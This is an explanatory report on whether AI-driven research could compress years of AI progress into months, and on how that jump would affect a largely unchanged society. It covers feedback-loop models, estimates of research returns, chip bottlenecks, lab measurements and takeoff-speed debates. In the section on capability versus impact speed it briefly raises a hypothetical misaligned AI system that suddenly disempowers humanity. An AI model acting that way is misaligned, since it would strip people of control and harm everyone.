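# What a months-long jump in AI capability would do to a society that had not yet changed

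## The scenario and the argument behind it

An AI system that can do the work of an AI researcher can help build its own successor. The leading AI companies already use their systems this way, mostly to write and test code, and some researchers think the practice could compress several years of progress into a few months. Benjamin Todd describes this scenario in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In his scenario, AI is still far from able to do most jobs but is especially good at coding and AI research. Ten million digital researchers in a data centre work on improving the algorithms they run on. Less than a year later there are 300 million of them, now smarter than people, and their owners set them to work on chips, robots, science and then the wider economy. Todd thinks the change could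 take months and arrive "in a world that looks otherwise similar to today", causing massive disruption.

He offers this as a possibility to prepare for. He thinks a self-sustaining loop is more likely than not, but is unsure how far it would go and does not expect the automated programmer that might start it to exist in 2027. Others have since become more alarmed. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, said he now expected the explosion in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected these warnings, but added that most people in that small community still thought such extreme risks were a few years away,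 and that many of the premises remain hotly contested.

### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that would have taken years at the earlier pace but takes months. It is called a software intelligence explosion if AI systems cause it by improving AI algorithms and software, without needing more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this route because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

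I. J. Good argued as early as 1965, in a passage that Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* reprints, that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. The passage doesn't specify how fast this would happen. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classified takeoffs as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes, hours or days). Todd's scenario is a moderate takeoff.

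An overnight jump, nicknamed "foom" in the early debate, is therefore a different claim, and Todd writes that few people now find it plausible because experiments and training runs take time. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Oxford institute Forethought, argued in an essay for the AI blog Planned Obsolescence that a months-long jump does not require a break in the trend. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run enormous numbers of copies. The copies that available chips can run at once make up an AI workforce, whose size is expressed as an equivalent number of human workers. If that workforce is put to work on AI research, progress passes through the same intermediate stages as before, only much faster, so a smooth curve of past results does not rule out a jump.

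A jump requires progress to speed up, so fast but steady progress doesn't count as one. The economist Noah Smith observes, in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, that AI went in about three years from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated human mathematicians, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. The present seems to lie somewhere between steady progress and a jump. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal work for eleven weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of past progress in one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI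 to speed up its own development?*. That is a marked acceleration, but it falls short of compressing years of progress into months. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

At the slow end, the transformation takes five to twenty years or more. Todd associates this view mainly with economists, who expect chips and robots to drive the change and software to play a small part. The end point might be just as strange, but people would have years to see it coming. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a broader change, in which decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development happen in years or months. A capability jump might lead to that, but the term covers only what AI systems can do, not how quickly medicine or engineering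 would follow.

A jump can also be uneven across tasks. Narrow capability is skill at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as coding and mathematics, while broad capability is skill across most economically useful work. Todd's scenario starts with narrow capability and assumes that a large enough effort in AI research turns it into broad capability.

### Two readings of "a world like today"

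A society that "had not yet changed" can mean one that still has roughly the present jobs, weapons and habits when the jump begins, because AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work or led to major changes in the law. For this to happen, companies must automate AI research before anyone automates most other work. Chan and colleagues think they may well do so, because AI research happens largely on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work that AI companies know best. Any company that automated it would also gain a large advantage over its rivals.

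It can also mean that the world stays the same during the jump, because nobody can replace factories, laws and skills in a few months, whatever the software does. New chip plants take years to build and equip. Chan and colleagues argue that safeguards such as new laws, institutions and physical protections may also take years, so a government that started only after seeing the capabilities would finish too late.

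Either reading can be true without the other. Todd thinks it quite likely that progress slows after 2028, that AI earns substantial revenue for some years while remaining poor at long-range planning, and that the loop starts only in the 2030s. The jump would then happen in a world with more robots and perhaps more intense conflict. That world would already have changed, but its factories and laws might take just as long to replace once the jump began. A society that had not changed before the jump could also change quickly once it started, since Todd expects digital workers to fit into existing jobs and so spread faster than earlier technologies did.

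The slowness of the physical world limits both what anyone can build with a new capability and how fast anyone can build protection against it.

### The speed of capability and the speed of impact

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes two speeds that discussions of AI often conflate. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows from significant to transformative, comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

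For capability, he mostly measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. For impact, he measures how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5 per cent to 20 per cent.

In Davidson's capability measure, a task is "readily" automatable if automating it would be profitable and if organisations that made it a priority could finish the engineering and reorganisation within a year. By this measure, a jump lasting a few months could be over before even a determined firm had finished adapting to it.

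The economic impact of AI could grow more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of the economy, and if those obstacles gave way gradually over decades, a fast gain in capability would have a slow effect. Limited physical capital could also slow the impact. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold as long as technology and the stock of physical capital stay fixed. On the other hand, more advanced systems might be easier to adopt than their predecessors, so their impact could catch up quickly. Davidson gives an extreme case in which regulation holds the economic effect of AI near zero until a misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, suddenly disempowers humanity. Economic statistics would have given no warning, which is why he calls them lagging indicators.

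In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, distinguishes the time until an AI system has a particular capability, the time until there is some impact in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Members of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, were forecasting a capability when they predicted a "superhuman AI researcher" for 2027. Predicting a date for mass unemployment or an epidemic would need further argument.

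### Disruption, tested on mathematics

Disruption is harm or breakdown caused by a change that happens faster than those affected can adjust. Even a very large change may not be disruptive if they can keep up with it. AI's gain in mathematics in 2026 is a hard test of this definition, because it was enormous and most people never noticed it.

According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it was clear from about the middle of May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October the company released 722 papers with results from an internal model, and later retracted some of them because of mistakes. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime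 numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

Mathematics was slow to adjust. Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had already signed a declaration describing a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their discipline. OpenAI's October release left mathematicians scrambling to assess which results were correct and which mattered, according to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*.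 One of them, Tim Santens, told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of these results "complete science fiction". No human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which machines checked in a day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided whether to pay because, its president explained in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

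Hardly anyone outside mathematics had anything to adjust to. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes, and mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* concedes that the crisis might seem inconsequential to other people, but points to MRI scanners, which now need far fewer scans thanks to mathematics from the mid-2000s. Such mathematics reaches patients through engineers and new machines.

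By the definition, AI mathematics began to disrupt mathematicians but did not disrupt the public. Even for mathematicians, the turmoil does not yet seem to amount to harm. The same author is among many mathematicians who see a chance to value understanding above solving problems, and if doctoral training and peer review change in time, the field will have adjusted. The public would face disruption too if the skill carried over to other work, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* leaves open whether it will. Proving such a theorem may resemble the mathematical optimisation by which researchers improve AI, in which case the result foreshadows faster progress in general. Or the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and the same models may struggle to plan a wedding. The disruption from a capability gain depends on whom the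 gain reaches and what they would have to change, so nobody can predict it from the size of the gain alone.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a capability jump to disrupt a society much like the present one runs as follows.

1. The jump is possible: AI systems could bring about years of AI progress in months.
2. The world would still resemble today's, both when the jump began and while it ran.
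3. The new capability would quickly reach actors able to use it.
4. The people affected would adjust more slowly than the change arrived.

Premises 2 and 3 are in tension, because if everyone adopted the new capability at once, the world would soon stop resembling today's. The argument therefore needs a few laboratories, governments, firms or criminals to adopt it quickly while most of the people they affect adopt it slowly. The argument depends only partly on premise 1. Smith points out that people usually adopt a technology once it crosses some threshold of usefulness, and that its local effect on productivity is then very rapid, as with electrification. Steady progress could therefore bring sudden changes of this kind without a jump in capability.

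Most of the published dispute concerns premise 1, and much of it is about the returns to research effort, written *r*, which measure whether added effort outweighs the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Todd asks whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, would at least double the algorithms' quality. After full automation, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues think the evidence, which they call preliminary and mixed, favours acceleration. The writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose arguments Noahpinion summarises, doubt it because each advance has taken more resources than the last. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, says progress might flatten off even if AI replaces the full range of human research skills.

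An older forecast by Christiano conflicts with premise 2. He predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year, so much of the transformation would be visible before its fastest phase.

Premise 3 concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who can build it to those who use it in ordinary work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades. But some users may not have to wait for a company's products or permission if they can obtain a capable open-weight model. The developer of such a model has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it.

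The dispute over premise 4 is about response time, the time an institution takes to notice a change, decide what to do and carry it out. Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse's institute, warns in its newsletter that there would be no time for extended deliberation and "slow trial and error". But AI might also speed up adjustment. Chan and colleagues, though concerned, expect that threats and countermeasures in computer security could both move at the speed of AI systems. Whether defenders keep up depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how the cost and speed of attacking compare with those of defending. The balance may be different in biology, where a virus spreads by itself but people have to be vaccinated one at a time.

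## Whether years of AI progress could be compressed into months

### The feedback loop

A software intelligence explosion would run on a loop. AI systems do AI research, which yields new systems that are more capable or need less compute to run. The company then uses these systems for the next round of research. Since it can run more copies of the more efficient systems on the same chips, each round starts with more and better researchers than the last.

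The AI workforce would be large from the start. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is one researcher's working day, the chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies now employ.

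A workforce thousands of times larger would not make research thousands of times faster, because many of its members would duplicate each other's work, wait for experiments to finish or depend on a result nobody had found yet. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, but Chan and colleagues point out that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers today, so a large increase should matter too.

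Engineers have long used better computer chips to run better tools for designing chips. This feedback loop never caused explosive progress, because people still did most of the work. As AI systems replace people on more research tasks, each improvement in software speeds up a larger share of the work on the next one.

### When the loop accelerates

To work out the returns to research effort, r, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

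rate of improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster improvements come when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many copies. Then r is λ divided by β.

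If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last and progress fades. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last until r drops, which must happen eventually because computation has physical limits.

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated it from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. The data therefore support acceleration but don't rule out that progress would fade.

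The average values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the pace of progress by about 31 per cent, so each doubling takes only 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software improvement.

| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes | Months since full automation | Pace at its end, compared with today |
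|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

Progress becomes more than ten times as fast as it is today during the ninth doubling, about a year and a half after full automation. At that point, what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Most of the compression comes late. In the first twelve months, the software improves only about as much as it would in seventeen months at today's pace. The next five months bring another two years of progress at that pace. If this calculation is right, observers would see a year of fast but not extraordinary progress before the jump became obvious.

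The result depends heavily on its inputs. If the first doubling took 7.6 months, which corresponds to the older estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same climb would last about 29 months. The λ value of 1.40 is also unusually high, since it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the output. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that λ in this kind of model is at most 1, because people working side by side duplicate each other's efforts. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the climb to almost two years.

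The estimates of r may also be too high, because they come from years in which companies were buying far more chips. Some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may have come from the chips, in which case r would be lower when the number of chips stays fixed. Other errors lower the estimates. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they count all researchers equally, although even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

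### How much progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled how far such a loop would go before it ran down. Their calculation needs four inputs: the immediate speed-up when a company first deploys AI researchers, the value of r, the distance to the limits of what software can achieve, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. The first input is an important difference from Chan and colleagues' calculation, which includes no immediate speed-up and starts from today's pace.

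In the Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They count a year of progress as what companies now gain in a year from additional chips and better software together, so software alone would have to match that combined gain. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

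The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has illustrated what a millionfold improvement in software might mean. A company could go from 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people to 30 million superintelligent systems that think 120 times as fast as people.

Todd makes a simpler estimate for 80,000 Hours. Algorithms have become more efficient, so the number of models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year for the past five years. Three years of tripling multiplies the number by 27. If that progress happened in one year, the 10 million digital researchers in his scenario would become 270 million, which he rounds up to 300 million. They would also be smarter. Todd writes that three years of progress is more than the gap between the original GPT-4, which was poor at mathematics and coding, and GPT-5, which won gold at the Maths Olympiad.

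All these figures count from the point when AI systems can do the whole research job. They do not establish when companies will reach that point, or whether they will.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Chan and colleagues put the share at 1 per cent in March and describe it as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

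These shares measure how much of the work AI does, but a company can automate much of its work without going much faster if people still do the parts that limit the pace. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring the speed-up, and put the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times, after allowing for other uncertainties. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and found that growth in computing power did not explain it. On those figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

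Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mostly as an assistant. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace of AI development could increase further by default. In his reply, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

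The estimate could be too high, because METR used an index of tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Still, it is much better evidence than staff impressions. Diario Popular reports that in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Individual tasks may go that much faster, but by METR's main estimate, the company's overall rate of progress had not doubled.

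### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating today if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and a software intelligence explosion would require it.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

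return to research effort × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research effort at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them both seem to have tripled each year. From Epoch's data they estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient (one step on a natural logarithmic scale) adds 6.5 points to the index. Nobody has directly measured how much one more point on the index raises research productivity, so they calculate how large the effect would have to be. It would have to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent. One point is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

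They then compare this threshold with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15 per cent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

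On this calculation, the loop is not yet strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The figure also describes only tasks that people do, while research depends on chips as well. Correcting for either problem would push the result further below the threshold.

The threshold is much less certain than the comparison suggests. The return to research effort is nearly the same quantity as r, except that their measure of effort includes computing power as well as people. If it were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, just under the estimate of 9. The assumed pace of algorithmic progress matters as much. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain per year but also list an estimate of tenfold, which would cut the threshold to about 7 per cent if research effort grew as they assume. But effort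 may have grown faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So although the calculation is decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself up to the middle of 2026, it is poor evidence about 2027.

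The result from Cunningham and colleagues is consistent with METR's finding, because a loop below the threshold still speeds up research as long as companies keep adding people and chips, which they are doing. It is also consistent with values of r above 1, because those describe a future in which AI does all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues describe companies in which people still do much of it.

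### Experiments need chips

Even if AI systems could do every research task, they would be limited by the supply of chips they had to share. Researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs about 10 per cent. Twenty million AI researchers with the same chips as before could therefore test few of their ideas.

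How much this matters depends on whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of labour and computing power to estimate how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments do need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full-scale training in the same proportion.

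Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and AI researchers might get better at this or choose approaches that need fewer experiments. But researchers may learn little from small runs about what works at the largest scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for initial training had become about 1.5 times as efficient per year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest. Some of the best ideas seem to help only with huge amounts of computing power. In an extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop helping researchers who had a fixed set of chips, because the algorithms would need more computing power than those chips could provide.

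However, companies may have found such algorithms because they were looking for them. A company that expects to own far more chips next year has little reason to search for methods that suit a small number. If the supply were fixed, researchers might look for and find different improvements. Nobody has tested this on a large scale, so the shortage of chips for experiments remains the most serious known obstacle to a jump driven by software alone. The obstacle would be weaker in practice, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

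### Data and the tasks AI does badly

Much of AI's past progress came from training on internet text. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of this text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that are better than they are. A model can instead generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This works well where a computer can check success quickly, as in the parts of AI research where a system can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster. So a shortage of data seems unlikely to stop AI systems from improving their successors, though it could limit what those successors can do in other areas.

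Tasks that AI cannot do are harder to assess. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if it makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, in which progress is fast on the parts that AI can improve and then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

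METR had AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. This was a single, narrow task, and newer agents may do better, but the result suggests that a larger AI workforce can use up the easy ideas quickly.

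The opposing argument is mainly theoretical. Davidson and three economists showed mathematically that automation could overcome such bottlenecks if it advanced fast enough. Their model covers hardware as well as software, so it gives less support to a jump without new chips. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

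### Training takes time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the table above, the third doubling takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Doublings that fast would require companies either to improve models without retraining them from scratch or to achieve several doublings with each new generation.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that there may be ways around two obstacles to rapid progress, long training runs and costly experiments. A company can repeatedly improve a finished model through further training, or use better algorithms to reach the same capability in a shorter run. How far either method can go is unknown.

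Ord shows why the length of a round matters so much. He calls it the generation time, borrowing the term for the time from one infection to the next when a disease spreads. The equation that Chan and colleagues use treats improvement as continuous, as if every gain went back into research at once. When r is above 1, the equation therefore leads to infinite progress at a definite date, which with their numbers is less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues say the model breaks down there, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips can only run so fast.

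Ord proves that if gains arrive in separate rounds, progress can become infinite by a definite date only if the rounds shrink toward zero length fast enough. He illustrates this with an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, they then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so they complete infinitely many doublings in four years. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so growth can still be faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

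Ord considers it very likely that there is a minimum time for each round of improvement. Improving the code around a model may take seconds, improving its initial training takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines takes decades. The shortest rounds affect only a small part of the whole system and would soon run out of improvements to make. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would come in phases. Progress would first speed up as AI replaced people and shortened each round, then settle at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off.

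This weakens the case for unlimited acceleration more than the case for a capability jump. A steady tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year, and Ord warns that it would bring many of the same dangers. The minimum length of a round sets the maximum steady rate, so he suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

His analysis also implies that even a perfect measurement of r today would not settle whether an explosion will happen. Returns above 1 over some period are evidence for one, but the outcome depends on returns at levels of capability that nobody has reached yet.

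### Forecasts of an acceleration

Surveys and individual forecasts differ widely, partly because they cover different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey, asked AI researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. They typically gave a 41 to 60 per cent chance that the argument was broadly correct, a figure that had barely changed since 2016. The argument covers all technology, so the outcome it describes would require more than a jump in AI capability.

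In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts and forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave 20 per cent and the median forecaster 8 per cent, Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's near doubling of pace by October 2026 was measured differently and concerns one company, but it makes these odds look low.

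In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, extend the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete and find that AI would be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, though they call such extrapolations tentative. Even if Clark is right about the date, an intelligence explosion might not follow, because progress could still slow with each successor.

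### Why a narrow jump is likelier than a broad one

The loop needs AI systems that are good at AI research, but they need not be able to run a hospital ward, negotiate a contract or carry out a laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capability to improve algorithms from the capability to produce economic value more widely. Only the first appears in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so it could advance rapidly while the second improved slowly. They think this is the more likely outcome in the near term.

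Models learn from clear results, which are easier to get in some fields than in others. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof in moments, so a model can learn from thousands of results. Attempts to break into a test computer also either succeed or fail, and Chan and colleagues name computer security alongside mathematics as a field where AI could become superhuman long before it is superhuman in general. In biology, feedback often comes from slow, noisy and expensive experiments. Ord notes that without a clear way to rate a model's answers, even unlimited computing power might not make current designs good at a task.

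Scientists' use of AI is consistent with this. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports that Anthropic studied about 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. Researchers in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 per cent of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2 per cent of the research sessions in Claude Code. Collecting data takes 28.6 per cent of researchers' working time, but only about 12 per cent of the sessions concerned it. Computer scientists are quicker to try such tools, so usage is only a rough guide to what AI can do.

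Benchmarks could make a narrow jump look broader than it is. METR's best-known measure of progress is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take people. Ord points out that this measure could rise to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the routine computer tasks in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

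A narrow jump would directly threaten computer systems and change the work of programmers and mathematicians. It would have much less effect on jobs and dangers that depend on physical work or on judgements that nobody can check quickly. But a narrow jump could quickly become a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might discover how models can learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Companies could then train AI for work that offers little data and slow feedback.

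## Whether the rest of the world would still resemble today

A jump in AI capability could begin in a narrow area while people still did almost all other work. If it broadened within months, AI able to do most jobs would arrive in an economy that had made little use of earlier systems. Paul Christiano argued against this scenario long before his 2026 warnings, because he expected weaker AI to have transformed the world before such capable AI arrived.

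### Christiano's argument and his test

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to figure out than the real thing, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. AI that falls a little short should therefore come before incredibly capable AI. Christiano expects this lesser system to be nearly as useful, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Very powerful AI would then emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening".

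He calls this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with an overnight one. To make the claim testable, he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period that ended before the first one-year doubling began. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the usual rate. In the fast takeoff that he thought less likely, growth would jump from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent, with no period of around 30 per cent in between.

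History mostly supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The candidates it found date from thousands of years ago, including one between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, periods for which estimates of output are very rough. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

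A world could pass his test and still change very suddenly, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300 per cent of human output. The table works back from that point, with human output held at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
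|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, but nearly all of the increase comes in the last two of those years. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, total output would rise by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the test would fail. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI companies' revenue has recently grown four- to fivefold a year. Revenue is a poor proxy for output, and industries rarely keep growing that fast once they are large, but the margin between passing and failing the test is narrow.

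### Why a weaker system might change little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued with Christiano over the post in 2021. He accepts that some weaker system will always come first, but denies that it must have much effect. The first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but none was a working aeroplane that merely flew 80 per cent slower.

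Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have most of our brain design and almost none of our technology, which suggests that a small improvement can open up many new abilities at once. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to grow more steadily. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could still stumble on a design that generalises as widely as the human brain does.

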